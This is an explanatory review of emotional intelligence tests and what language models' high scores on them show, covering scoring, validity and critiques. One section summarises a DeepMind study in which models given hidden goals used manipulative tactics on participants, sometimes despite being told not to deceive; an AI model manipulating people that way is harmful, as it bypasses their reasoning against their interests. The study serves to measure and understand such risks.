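# What emotional intelligence benchmarks for language models measure, and whether emotional skill enables manipulation

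## What is emotional intelligence, and what would it mean to measure it?

Emotional intelligence (EI) is the ability to perceive, use, understand and manage emotions, both one's own and other people's. Psychologists proposed it as a form of intelligence in 1990 and have been developing and debating tests of it ever since. More recently, researchers have given these tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% on five tests where people had averaged 56%. Interpreting these scores requires knowing what the tests measure. Whether the scores are a cause for concern depends on what people and machines can do with emotional skill, which may include manipulating others.

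### The four branches

In the field's founding article, *Emotional intelligence* (1990), American psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer defined emotional intelligence (EI) as the ability to keep track of one's own and others' feelings, tell them apart, and use what one learns to decide what to think and do.

Critics objected to calling this an intelligence, and Mayer and Salovey (1993) defended the word in *The Intelligence of Emotional Intelligence*. They argued that knowing what another person feels is an ability because one can get it right or wrong, whereas an extravert's liking for company is a preference. Critics also suspected a new label for social intelligence, an idea from 1920 that researchers had struggled to separate from general intelligence. Mayer and Salovey replied that emotion is a narrower subject. For example, one old intelligence-test question is what to do on finding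 a stamped, addressed letter. Answering it takes social knowledge but hardly any reasoning about emotion.

In 1997 the two psychologists sorted the abilities into four groups, which they called branches after the tree-like diagram they drew. Mayer, Salovey and Caruso (2008), in *Emotional intelligence*, illustrate this four-branch model with a young man visiting a friend who lies unconscious in hospital after a car accident:

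- Perceiving emotions: he sees worry in the relatives' faces, and notices in himself fear and a guilty relief at having escaped the accident.
- Using emotions to help thinking: the anxiety around him pulls his attention away from himself, and the energy of his own fear moves him to go and talk to the family.
- Understanding emotions: he works out that their shock is a sudden mixture of surprise and sadness, and how it is likely to change with time.
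- Managing emotions: he steadies himself, asks the parents how they are holding up, and listens.

The ability model does not require the kindness that the young man shows. *The ability model of emotional intelligence* (Mayer, Caruso and Salovey, 2016) includes managing other people's emotions "to achieve a desired outcome" among the skills of managing emotions. The 1997 wording had tied the regulation of emotion to emotional and intellectual growth, but in the later list the outcome is whatever the person wants. A swindler who calms nervous customers before they sign therefore uses the skill just as the visitor in the hospital does.

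### Ability, trait, empathy and theory of mind

A second body of research uses the same name for something rather different. Daniel Goleman's 1995 bestseller *Emotional Intelligence* added persistence, zeal and self-control to the early model, and Goleman later wrote that EI explained nearly 90% of the difference between star performers and average ones at work. Mayer and his co-authors have repeatedly called such figures unsupported. Academic versions of the broad idea followed, and the main one still in use is trait EI, which is measured by asking people to describe themselves, with statements such as "I understand my emotions well". Ability EI is measured by tasks that researchers score as more or less correct. *Embracing the Emotion in Emotional Intelligence Measurement* (Mortillaro and Schlegel, 2023) describes ability EI as maximal performance, the best a person can do, and trait EI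 as typical performance, what the person tends to do.

Scores of the two kinds go with different things. Psychologists express such relations as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). In the figures that Mayer and colleagues collected in 2008, one trait EI questionnaire correlated −.70 with neuroticism and .65 with extraversion. The leading ability test correlated −.08 and .11 with the same two traits. A high score on that questionnaire is thus to a large extent a report of being calm and outgoing. (Mayer, Salovey and Caruso receive royalties from the ability test, though the gap is too wide for that to matter much.)

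Empathy, in everyday use, includes feeling something of what another person feels, and usually caring about it. Some researchers call knowing what another person feels "cognitive empathy". This overlaps heavily with ability EI, but caring does not, since a bully may know exactly which remark will humiliate a classmate. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Its standard test is the false-belief task, in which a character leaves the room, someone moves her chocolate, and the test-taker says where she will look for it. The task need not involve emotion. Mortillaro and Schlegel complain that different fields study the recognition of emotion from faces and voices under the names "theory of mind", "emotion perception" and "cognitive empathy", each with its own tests. Because the terms are used this inconsistently, a test's name is weak evidence of what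 it measures.

### The tests

The best-known ability test is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), which covers all four branches. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) describes a shorter revision. The other tests relevant here cover only understanding or managing emotions: the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), the mixed-feelings part of the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK-Blends), and two written parts of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), which has a workplace setting.

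| Test | Items | What test-takers do | Source of the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCEIT | 141 | Identify emotions in faces and pictures, relate moods to thinking, work out how feelings blend and change, judge ways of managing them | Experts, or the average respondent |
| MSCEIT 2 | 83 | Work on similar problems, now with short videos and mostly multiple choice | A panel of experts, after discussion |
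| STEU | 42 | Read a situation and choose the likeliest of five emotions; in six items, choose the likeliest cause of an emotion | A theory of what causes emotions |
| STEM | 44 | Choose the most effective of four actions for someone in an unpleasant situation | Experts |
| GEMOK-Blends | 20 | Read 100 to 140 words and choose the pair of emotions that fits | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion |
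| GECo, regulation | 28 | Choose two of four thoughts they would have in a situation at work | A classification of helpful and unhelpful ways of coping |
| GECo, management | 20 | Choose one of five ways to deal with an emotional colleague or client | A theory of conflict management |

For example, one item from the STEU reads, "A supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's work." Test-takers choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.

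The answer key comes from appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from how a person judges an event. *Psychometric Properties and Criterion Validity of STEU-B and STEM-B in Chinese Context* summarises the psychologist Ira Roseman's version, in which seven kinds of judgment combine to give 17 emotions. Three of them are enough to determine the answer for Alfonso. The event suits him, which rules out regret and sadness. It has already happened, which rules out hope, because hope requires uncertainty. The remaining options are joy and relief. In the theory, joy comes from gaining something good and relief from getting rid of something bad. Alfonso has got rid of something bad, so the answer is relief. A test-taker who chooses joy gets no credit, although many people in Alfonso's situation would be overjoyed.

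Each item in the management part of the GECo has five options, one for each of five styles of handling conflict: accommodating, collaborating, compromising, competing and avoiding. Each style is correct in four of the 20 items, so someone who always chose the collaborative option, which sounds the nicest, would score 20%.

In the STEU, the STEM, GEMOK-Blends and these two parts of the GECo, test-takers read about a situation and pick an answer from a list, without having to comfort anyone. Mayer and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that people can have an ability and not use it when it would help, so a test score only weakly predicts what someone will do on a given occasion.

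### Who decides what is correct

The correct answers on a test of emotions are open to dispute, unlike those on an arithmetic test. Test-makers have tried at least five ways of setting them, and each relies on an assumption.

The oldest scoring method is consensus, which treats the most common answer as the best one. Mayer and Salovey first defended it by arguing that emotional expression evolved as a shared signal, so most people should read it correctly. But under this method, people lose marks for noticing what most others miss. The original MSCEIT therefore came to rely on experts. Twenty-one emotion researchers answered the questions separately, and each answer earned credit in proportion to the share of researchers who had chosen it. An option chosen by 81% of them was worth 0.81 of a point.

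The STEU instead bases its correct answers on a theory of emotion. The test-maker can then give a reason for every answer, as in the Alfonso example. But any mistake in the theory becomes a mistake in the scoring, and Mayer and colleagues add that not everyone will accept the same theory. Researchers also tried target scoring, in which the person in the photograph or story reports what he or she felt. They abandoned it, partly because it suits only some questions and partly because people's reports of their own feelings can be odd.

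The MSCEIT 2 uses what its makers call veridical scoring. Eight psychologists received manuals of 12 to 22 pages summarising the research on each branch, marked every option, and then discussed their disagreements. The panel discarded six of the 159 items. This is probably the most careful of the five procedures, but it excludes questions on which well-informed people continue to disagree, and emotional life has many of those. The video items turned out to be too easy, so the researchers later made them harder by cancelling the partial credit that the panel had allowed for some answers.

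### What makes a test valid

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, but it also applies to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles presenting benchmarks and found that 53% offered evidence of construct validity. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing scores.

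The parts of construct validity are easiest to see in a test that lacks it. Suppose a company sells a "Test of Emotional Insight" whose fifty questions are all like "Which of these words is closest in meaning to 'morose'?" Despite its name, the test measures vocabulary. Some of the usual checks would reveal this, and others would not.

A test is reliable if it gives a person about the same score on two occasions, or on two halves of the test. A test must be reliable to measure anything well, but it can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. A vocabulary test presented as a test of emotional intelligence, for example, would be highly reliable. The MSCEIT 2 as a whole scores .88 on a common index of consistency with a maximum of 1, but its scale for using emotions (now called "connecting" emotions) scores only .56.

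A test has content validity if its questions cover every important part of the quality it is meant to measure. The fake test lacks content validity because knowing emotion words belongs to the understanding branch, and the test has no questions on the other three branches. Anyone could see this from the definition of EI, without testing people.

Convergent validity means that a test's scores agree with scores on other tests of the same quality. A disguised vocabulary test might well pass this check. MacCann (2006) introduced the STEU and the STEM in the thesis *New Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence*, gave both tests to 207 psychology students, and found that scores on each related strongly to vocabulary. The disguised test would therefore agree fairly well with two serious EI tests, because all three reward knowledge of words.

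Discriminant validity means that a test's scores agree less with tests of different qualities than with tests of the same quality. The fake test would fail this check because its scores would correlate with those of an ordinary vocabulary test about furniture and weather almost as strongly as the reliability of the two tests allows.

Criterion validity means that scores predict the real-world outcomes that the quality should affect. Only modest correlations can be expected, because so much else shapes what people do. In 2008, Mayer and colleagues considered correlations of .10 to .20 with complex behaviour satisfactory and anything above .30 very good. The fake test could correlate that well with university grades, because vocabulary helps with essays. Researchers therefore look for incremental validity, meaning prediction beyond what existing measures already give. In MacCann's study, the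 STEU explained a further 8% of the variation in psychology grades beyond what vocabulary and personality explained, whereas the fake test would add roughly nothing.

Factor structure describes which questions' scores rise and fall together across people. If the four branches are four separate abilities, answers should form four clusters. The fake test would form one cluster, and its sellers might point to that as proof of a single emotional intelligence. But one cluster would show only that something unites the questions, not that it is emotional intelligence. Questions on different subjects may also fail to form separate clusters. Mayer and colleagues conceded in 2016 that no distinct ability for using emotions had emerged from the MSCEIT, perhaps because people solve the problems meant to test it by understanding emotions.

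A test has measurement invariance when its items relate to the quality being measured in the same way in two groups, so that the groups' scores are comparable. If a test of emotional intelligence also depends on skill in English, people who learned the language as adults may be as perceptive about feelings as native speakers and still score lower. The MSCEIT 2's developers checked each item for this kind of difference between women and men and across four racial and ethnic groups. The check flagged twelve items, and a committee recommended removing six.

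Invariance is a much bigger assumption when comparing people with language models. The evidence linking EI scores to friendships, symptoms or work comes from studies of people. Treating 81% and 56% as measures of the same ability assumes that a correct answer about Alfonso indicates the same thing in a language model as in an undergraduate.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, often against that person's interests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, in which the persuader offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they survive the other person's scrutiny. The paper classes deception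 as manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion is separate because it forcibly restricts a person's choices.

A woman wants her brother to have a mole examined. Showing him survival rates for early and late diagnosis would be rational persuasion, while inventing a cousin who died of skin cancer would be manipulation. The case is harder to classify if she deliberately frightens him by reminding him, truthfully, that his daughters could grow up without a father.

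The reminder plays on the brother's emotions, but the theory behind EI treats emotions as signals that carry information, and fear as a signal of threat. Fear in proportion to a real danger may therefore help him reason. The philosopher Robert Noggle, on whom Akbulut and colleagues draw, describes manipulation as inducing a "faulty mental state". By that standard, the reminder is fair if the danger is real, but manipulative if she stirs up more fear than the mole justifies. Whether an emotional appeal is manipulative then depends on whether the emotion fits the facts.

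Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden, harmful or intentional. Guilt-tripping often happens in plain sight, which counts against the view that manipulation has to be hidden. Harm is disputed because the invented cousin might save the brother's life. Akbulut and colleagues count the process itself as a harm even when the result is good, whereas the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Intention is hard to apply to language models. The DeepMind definition includes the word "deliberately", and it is far from clear what it would take for a model to do anything deliberately. Researchers can study the behaviour without settling that question if they leave intention out of the definition and look at what the influence does to a person's reasoning.

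Calling a model "manipulative" can mean that it could manipulate people, that it tends to do so unprompted, or that it succeeds. These are claims about its capability, its propensity, and its efficacy, which is how much its behaviour changes people. A con artist and a hospice nurse may read a frightened old man equally well but differ in their propensity to manipulate him. If he hangs up on the con artist, the con artist's efficacy is nil. Even a perfect EI test measures a capability and gives no direct information about propensity or efficacy.

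The DeepMind experiments, with 10,101 participants, show how researchers can measure capability, propensity and efficacy separately. To test capability, they gave the model a hidden goal and explicitly instructed it to use manipulative tactics. To test propensity, they gave it the hidden goal without those instructions, told it not to deceive, and measured how often it used the tactics anyway, although the hidden goal may itself have encouraged manipulation. To test efficacy, they compared changes in participants' beliefs and actions with those of people who had only read information cards. The frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict the size of these changes. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because a conversation can contain both good arguments and tricks, and researchers can't tell from a change of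 mind alone which of them caused it.

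## Do the tests given to people measure what they claim to?

Most of the argument over ability tests of EI concerns the MSCEIT and its predecessor, the Multifactor Emotional Intelligence Scale (MEIS). Some criticisms were sound enough that the test-makers redesigned the test in response. Others relied on MEIS figures that did not recur with the MSCEIT.

### Is it an intelligence?

In *Emotional intelligence meets traditional standards for an intelligence*, Mayer, Caruso and Salovey (1999) set three conditions for an intelligence. It must consist of abilities that a test can measure. Those abilities must correlate with one another and with established kinds of intelligence, while still varying somewhat independently. They must also grow with age and experience. The psychologists gave the twelve tasks of the MEIS to 503 adults and 229 adolescents and reported that EI met all three conditions.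 The evidence for growth was the weakest because it came from comparing people of different ages rather than following the same people over time.

Locke (2005), in *Why emotional intelligence is an invalid concept*, objected that the definition of EI had become too broad to mean anything, and that EI was not a form of intelligence. The first objection applies to the popular version of EI, which includes traits such as zeal and persistence, but mostly not to the four-branch model. The second is harder to answer. On Locke's view, someone who works out why a colleague is sulking is applying ordinary intelligence to emotions, so there is no more need for a separate "emotional intelligence" than for a special intelligence about car engines.

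Locke's complaint could also be made about words or shapes, yet psychologists recognise verbal and spatial abilities because people who are good at one verbal task, for example, tend to do better at other verbal tasks than their general ability would predict. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a widely used map of human abilities, places such broad abilities in a layer beneath general intelligence. Whether Locke's complaint holds therefore depends on whether people who are good at one emotional task also do better at others than their general ability would predict, which can be tested with data.

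MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence* that tests of emotional intelligence (EI) do measure what they claim to. They proposed adding EI to the layer of broad abilities that make up intelligence, alongside visual processing and fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems). Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren supported the proposal using different tests in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*.

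*How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?* (2021) reports that most parts of the GECo correlate as strongly with fluid intelligence as with one another. The researchers count this in favour of EI, because an intelligence ought to overlap with other intelligences. But Locke could cite the same finding for his own view. If a test of understanding emotions correlates as strongly with abstract puzzles as with a test of managing emotions, much of the overlap between the two emotional tests may come from general reasoning.

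So psychologists can reasonably call EI an "intelligence", in the same modest sense in which they speak of spatial intelligence, but a particular test may still measure it badly.

### Scoring by the crowd

In 2001 Richard Roberts, Moshe Zeidner and Gerald Matthews scored the same people's answers to the MEIS in two ways, by how many ordinary respondents had given the same answer and by an expert key. If both methods identified the correct answers, the two sets of scores should nearly match, but they correlated only .48. The correlation was between .43 and .78 for three of the branches but only .02 for perceiving emotions, so a person's rank by one method barely predicted their rank by the other on that branch. The researchers emphasized a lower correlation of .26 between the general factors underlying the two sets of scores.

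When two keys disagree this badly, at least one of them is wrong, and there is reason to suspect the crowd's because it can reward a common mistake. Suppose a photograph shows a man who is smiling politely but isn't happy. If 70% of test-takers answer "happy", 20% answer "pretending" and 10% answer "surprised", each answer earns the share of people who chose it. A test-taker who correctly answers "pretending" gets 0.20 of a point, while one who answers "happy" gets 0.70 and the average test-taker gets 0.54 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1).

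Suppose a test has a hundred items with the same 70-20-10 split, and the majority is right on 80 of them while the 20% are right on the other 20. Someone who answers every item correctly earns 80 × 0.70 + 20 × 0.20 = 60 points. Someone who always gives the majority answer earns 70, and the average is 54. The perceptive person beats the average, which is why this kind of scoring can look sensible in practice, but scores lower than someone who can only predict what most people will say. If the majority were wrong on more than about a third of the items, the perceptive person would fall below average.

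Whatever percentage of people choose each answer, the most common one earns the most points, so someone more perceptive than most people can only match their score when the common answer is right, and scores lower when it is wrong.

Some researchers instead give a full point for the most common answer and nothing for the rest. Barchard and Russell (2006), in *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests*, showed that this penalises any minority with a different favourite answer, including a minority of experts. Proportional credit is fairer to groups whose favourite answer differs. In one of their examples, half of group A choose the first answer, a quarter the second, and an eighth each of the other two. They average 0.344 when scored against their own group's answers, and 0.35 when scored against a group B that splits 40 to 60 between the first two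 answers, even though B's favourite answer isn't theirs. But the protection fails when a small group agrees strongly among itself and disagrees strongly with everyone else, as one would expect of experts on fake smiles.

The test-makers replied with new data and an argument. The MEIS key had used only two experts, both of whom had helped write the test, while the MSCEIT key used 21. *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence* (Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, 2001) reports that when more than 2,000 people's MSCEIT answers were scored by both keys, the two sets of scores correlated at .98.

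That resolves the problem of the .26, but it is weaker evidence that the answers are correct than it appears. Twenty-one people picked at random from the public would also have produced a key close to the public's. It would be better evidence of expertise if experts agreed with one another more than laypeople do. In data that the test-makers published in 2003, they did so on only three of the eight tasks: the one with faces and the two on understanding emotions. Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, suspect that the expert and public keys converged because the test-makers had chosen items on which people largely agree, perhaps at the expense of quality. Even so, the two keys were unrelated or negatively related on 12 of the 141 items.

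Mayer and colleagues argued that agreeing with others is not the same as conforming. They compared their test to a reading test, where the right answer is the point that everyone else got from the passage. They added that parts of the standard adult intelligence test rely on a team's judgment of which answers deserve credit, and that composers rarely achieve originality by playing off key. These points answer the worry that the test penalises artists, but they are less convincing when most people are mistaken. In an example from the same article, most people asked why Billy beat up Bobby would say that Billy was unhappy with himself, whereas research available at the time suggested that bullies tend to have high self-esteem. A test-taker who answered according to that research would lose marks. The test-makers replied that findings in psychology are often reversed, which is true but hardly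 a reason to prefer the popular answer.

In their rejoinder, *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast*, the critics acknowledged that the keys agreed better but still considered the scoring problematic. The test-makers eventually came to agree, and the MSCEIT 2 is scored using the judgments of an expert panel instead of the crowd's opinion. The objection never applied to tests such as the STEU, whose key is derived from theory.

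### Structure and precision

The four-branch model predicts that answers will form four clusters, but different analyses of the MSCEIT have favoured one, three or four. This is partly because three of the branches asked test-takers to rate things from 1 to 5. Some people tend to give high or low ratings whatever the question, which makes answers to different questions correlate for reasons unrelated to emotion.

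Asking for several ratings of the same picture causes a similar problem. A test-taker who sees great joy in a face will usually report little sadness in it, so the two ratings amount to one judgment. Andrew Maul accounted for this in an item-by-item analysis in 2011 and found no strong reason to prefer a model with four abilities to a model with one. Fiori and colleagues reply that people can see joy and sadness in the same face, and that the problem mainly affects the perceiving branch.

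Their own study asked how precisely the MSCEIT measures people at different levels of ability. They gave it to 729 French-speaking Belgians and used item response theory, which treats the chance of a correct answer as depending on both the person and the item. In its simplest form, the probability is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the person's ability, with 0 as the average, and b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a person has an even chance of getting it right. Take an easy item with b = −1. Someone at −1 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, an average person 73%, someone at +2 about 95% and someone at +3 about 98%. The item separates weak test-takers from average ones quite well and hardly separates good ones from brilliant ones. In this model the information an item gives about a person is P × (1 − P), which here is more than five times as large at −1 as at +2.

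The MSCEIT consists largely of such items. It gave the most information about people more than one standard deviation below the average, which is roughly the bottom sixth. Above that level, people gave much the same answers whatever their ability. Fiori and colleagues concluded that the test suits clinical groups with low EI but not recruitment, where employers want to tell good candidates from average ones. They also found that on 15 of the 20 face items and 28 of the 30 picture items in the perceiving branch, the most common answer was that the emotion in question was absent, so people earned much of their credit on this branch by giving that answer.

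The MSCEIT 2 addresses much of this. Its mostly multiple-choice format avoids much of the trouble with rating scales, and its developers dropped some of the easiest items. Mayer and colleagues tested it on 3,000 people in the United States and Canada. They had registered in advance a prediction that a single ability could account for all the answers, but that model scored only .87 on an index of fit where 1 is perfect and their pass mark was .92. The four-branch model scored .93. A version without the branch for using emotions also passed, so the result supports dividing EI into parts but doesn't settle whether there are three or four.

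High scorers remain hard to tell apart. The test has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, like an IQ test. A person who scores 85 probably has a true score between 76 and 94, but for a person who scores 130 the range is 115 to 145, so they could be slightly above average or quite exceptional.

### Overlap and prediction

The overlap between ability EI and intelligence depends heavily on the branch. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found the most overlap in understanding emotions (Dana Joseph and Daniel Newman, 2010; Sally Olderbak and colleagues, 2019). That branch correlates with cognitive ability at about .4, and the others at about .2 or less. Overlap with personality is smaller. MSCEIT scores correlate on average about .25 with agreeableness and .17 with openness, although some studies have found that agreeableness explains a good deal more.

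These figures are consistent with ability EI being something separate, but they could also reflect measurement error, since an unreliable test correlates only weakly with any other measure.

People's ratings of their own EI bear little relation to their test scores. In the MSCEIT 2 sample, Mayer and colleagues asked test-takers to rate themselves on statements such as "I am an expert at reading other people's emotions". The ratings correlated −.07 with their scores. Wilhelm (2005), in *Measures of Emotional Intelligence*, had already concluded that self-reports and performance tests of EI show little or no convergence. People who feel sure of their insight into others have had few chances to check it, so their self-ratings may be wrong, though the test could also be at fault.

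Joseph and Newman found that, averaged over all jobs, ability EI added almost nothing to predictions of job performance based on cognitive ability and personality. People with higher EI did better in jobs with heavy emotional demands, such as those where employees must stay pleasant with customers, but slightly worse in jobs without such demands.

The evidence from education is better. A meta-analysis by Carolyn MacCann and colleagues (2020) found that ability EI explained a further 1.7% of the variation in academic performance beyond intelligence and personality. Tested separately, understanding emotions added 3.9% and managing them 3.6%. These gains are small, but so are those from most other measures that psychologists add to intelligence tests.

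People with higher MSCEIT scores also tend to have somewhat better relationships, greater life satisfaction and less use of illegal drugs, though most of these correlations are below .30. The psychologist Maureen O'Sullivan pointed out in 2007 that such results do not show that the test's answers are correct. Sharing your neighbours' beliefs about emotions may help you get along with them even when the beliefs are false. If so, a test that rewarded conventional opinion would predict popularity quite well. This is a problem for the evidence gathered with the original MSCEIT, but less so for tests whose answer keys do not come from popular opinion.

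The MSCEIT 2 should help settle the question, but the article introducing it reports no correlations with vocabulary, reasoning, personality or any life outcome. Mayer and colleagues expect it to predict such outcomes at least as well as the original did, and its better scoring makes that plausible, but they have yet to show it.

### Knowing and doing

In one GECo item, a colleague you like has just learned that he is losing his job, and you will be taking over his projects. He starts crying as he tells you, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. You could listen until he calms down a little and risk being late, cancel the meeting and take him for coffee, or apologise and suggest talking another day. The test-taker, probably sitting at a computer, answers without having to deal with a crying colleague or get to a meeting.

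Nathan Brody argued in 2004 that emotional intelligence tests measure knowledge about emotions, whereas ordinary intelligence tests require people to use the ability being tested. Solving an analogy takes reasoning, but someone can pick the best way to comfort a colleague on a test without being good at comforting people. A person can also know that raising their voice makes an argument worse and still do it, especially when tired.

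The objection is strongest for the managing branch, since nobody can regulate an emotion that the test has not aroused. It is weaker for understanding emotions, because working out that a frustrated friend will become angry if the delay continues is much the same task on paper as in life. The evidence is mixed on whether this knowledge carries over to real situations. Schlegel and colleagues cite research in which people who knew more about emotions and ways of regulating them came across as warmer and more competent in conflicts at work. But Fiori and colleagues point to several studies in which EI scores were unrelated to how people process emotional information. They take this as a sign that the tests measure crystallised intelligence, the knowledge a person has accumulated, and do not capture emotional processing that is quick and not deliberate.

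The GECo's section on regulating one's own emotions asks people which thoughts they would have in a given situation. For example, after an unfair rebuke from their boss, they might think of a client's praise or consider quitting. *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?* found that this section improved predictions of well-being and motivation more than any other part of the test, after accounting for fluid intelligence and personality, but that it did not belong with the other parts as a form of intelligence. Most likely, people who choose the calm thoughts are partly describing their habits. That would make the section useful for prediction but less of an ability test, because anyone who knows that brooding is unhelpful can choose the other answers.

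A good response also depends on what the person wants. Fiori and colleagues give the example of hiding your anger when a supervisor criticises you, which works well if you want to stay on good terms but badly if you want to keep your self-respect. The managing items in the MSCEIT 2 deal with this by naming the emotional outcome to aim for, so test-takers only have to judge what would bring it about. This makes the answers easier to defend, but test-takers no longer have to decide what to aim for, which may be the hardest part of a real quarrel.

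### The state of the four branches

Elfenbein (2025), in *Choices and Challenges in Measuring Emotional Intelligence in the Workplace*, treats EI as an umbrella term for related but distinct skills. On that view each branch needs its own evidence. Some of the most revealing comes from 221 people who took both the old and the new MSCEIT about two weeks apart. Mayer and colleagues report these correlations between the two tests, with "Connecting" as the new name for using emotions:

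| | New Perceiving | New Connecting | New Understanding | New Managing | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Perceiving | .41 | .26 | .21 | .33 | .38 |
| Old Using | .52 | .29 | .41 | .46 | .50 |
| Old Understanding | .77 | .71 | .93 | .87 | .91 |
| Old Managing | .55 | .19 | .49 | .61 | .53 |
| Old total | .66 | .44 | .60 | .66 | .69 |

Only the new test's Understanding branch correlates best with its old counterpart, though every branch should if each measured its own ability. Old Understanding scores correlate with new Perceiving scores more strongly than old Perceiving scores do, and with new Managing scores more strongly than old Managing scores do. They also correlate with the new total score much more strongly than the old total does. These correlations are corrected for unreliability and for the narrow range of a well-educated sample, which makes them higher and less certain,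 but the pattern is too consistent to dismiss.

Mayer and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that the new test kept and clarified the part of the old one that reflected real EI. They may be right, but one would also expect these results if both tests largely measured verbal reasoning, since Understanding is the branch closest to general intelligence. Giving the same 221 people a vocabulary test would have helped distinguish these explanations.

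Understanding emotions is therefore the best-supported branch and also the one most open to Locke's suspicion. The evidence for it holds across test formats and scoring methods, and it predicts grades beyond what intelligence tests predict. Managing emotions has the next-best support, at least as knowledge of what to do. In the MSCEIT 2 it correlates .91 with Understanding after allowing for measurement error, so the two are hard to distinguish in written tests. The tests also provide little evidence of whether people can manage emotions in emotionally charged situations.

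Perceiving emotions is a real skill, but the MSCEIT has measured it poorly. Roberts and colleagues found in 2006 that its perceiving tasks did not correlate with two established tests, one of fleeting facial expressions and one of emotion in the voice. The short videos in the new version are only weakly related to the rest of the perceiving branch. Perceiving scores in the new version correlate between .52 and .57 with the other branches, low enough for the test-makers to raise the possibility that perceiving is a separate intelligence.

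The weakest branch of the MSCEIT 2 tests using emotions to help thinking. Its scores are the least reliable and barely agree with those of its predecessor, and on one of its tasks some people recommended a cheerful mood for every job. Mayer and colleagues keep the branch because it slightly raises the reliability of the whole test and because analyses of several EI tests suggest that some such ability exists. They advise interpreting its scores with caution, and people who administer the test can now leave the branch out.

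## What does it show when a language model beats people on these tests?

The scores of 81% for models and 56% for people come from an experiment that Schlegel and colleagues ran in December 2024 and January 2025. They gave five tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times in separate conversations, and every model beat the human average on every test.

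| Test | Models' average | Weakest to strongest model | People's average | Random guessing | People in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 78% | 75–83% | 52% | 25% | 112 Australian undergraduates |
| STEU | 78% | 72–85% | 60% | 20% | 200 Australian undergraduates |
| GEMOK-Blends | 85% | 80–90% | 67% | 20% | 180 online workers |
| GECo, regulation | 86% | 78–92% | 56% | 50% | 149 students and university staff |
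| GECo, management | 75% | 67–85% | 45% | 20% | 149 students and university staff |

ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 did best, averaging 84%, and Gemini did worst with 76%. These models are about two years old, and newer ones are far more capable in general, so current models would probably score higher.

The models tended to get the same items right and wrong, with agreement of .88 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. Their results matched people's results less closely. The proportion of people who answered an item correctly correlated .46 with the proportion of model runs that did.

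### How large is the lead?

The human averages come from the studies that introduced the tests between 2008 and 2019, mostly with students. For the second part of their study, Schlegel and colleagues recruited 467 adults in the United States and Britain, who between them took all five original tests. They averaged 69% on the STEM, compared with 52% for the Australian students, and 54% on the management part of the GECo, compared with 45% for the earlier sample. On the other three tests they scored within three points of the earlier samples. Measured against these adults, the models' average lead falls from 25 points to 19, although the comparison is imperfect because the adults took shortened versions of the STEM and the STEU.

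The significance tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. Schlegel and colleagues counted 60 test-takers on the machine side, but they had six models that each answered ten times. Running each model a thousand times would have made the results look even more certain without adding any models. On GEMOK-Blends, they report a t statistic of 7.6, which measures the size of a gap relative to its uncertainty. Researchers usually look for a value above about 2. Counting each model once lowers the statistic to about 2.4, so the models' lead on that test only narrowly passes the usual threshold. Even six overstates the number of independent models, since ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1 and Copilot all run on OpenAI's models.

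A bigger problem is that, in the two parts of the GECo, people had to say what they would think or do at work, whereas models were told to choose the correct option. In the regulation part, test-takers choose two of four thoughts and earn half a point for each of the two helpful ones, so random answers average 50%. People averaged 56%, probably because many were reporting habits they knew were unhelpful. The 30-point gap is therefore between the best answers models can give and people's descriptions of themselves.

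On the other three tests, people and models alike had to give the best answer. The models scored higher than the average newer participant, by 9 points on the STEM, 15 on the STEU and 17 on GEMOK-Blends. But if scores follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the participants would have scored at least as high as the models' average on the STEM, and about one in nine on each of the other two.

### A score belongs to a model and a prompt

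Chatbots had done well on such tests before. In 2023 Elyoseph and colleagues gave ChatGPT the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, in which test-takers write about how fictional characters would feel. ChatGPT scored 2.8 standard deviations above the general population, and 4.3 a month later. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) found that GPT-4o also beat typical human scores on the STEU.

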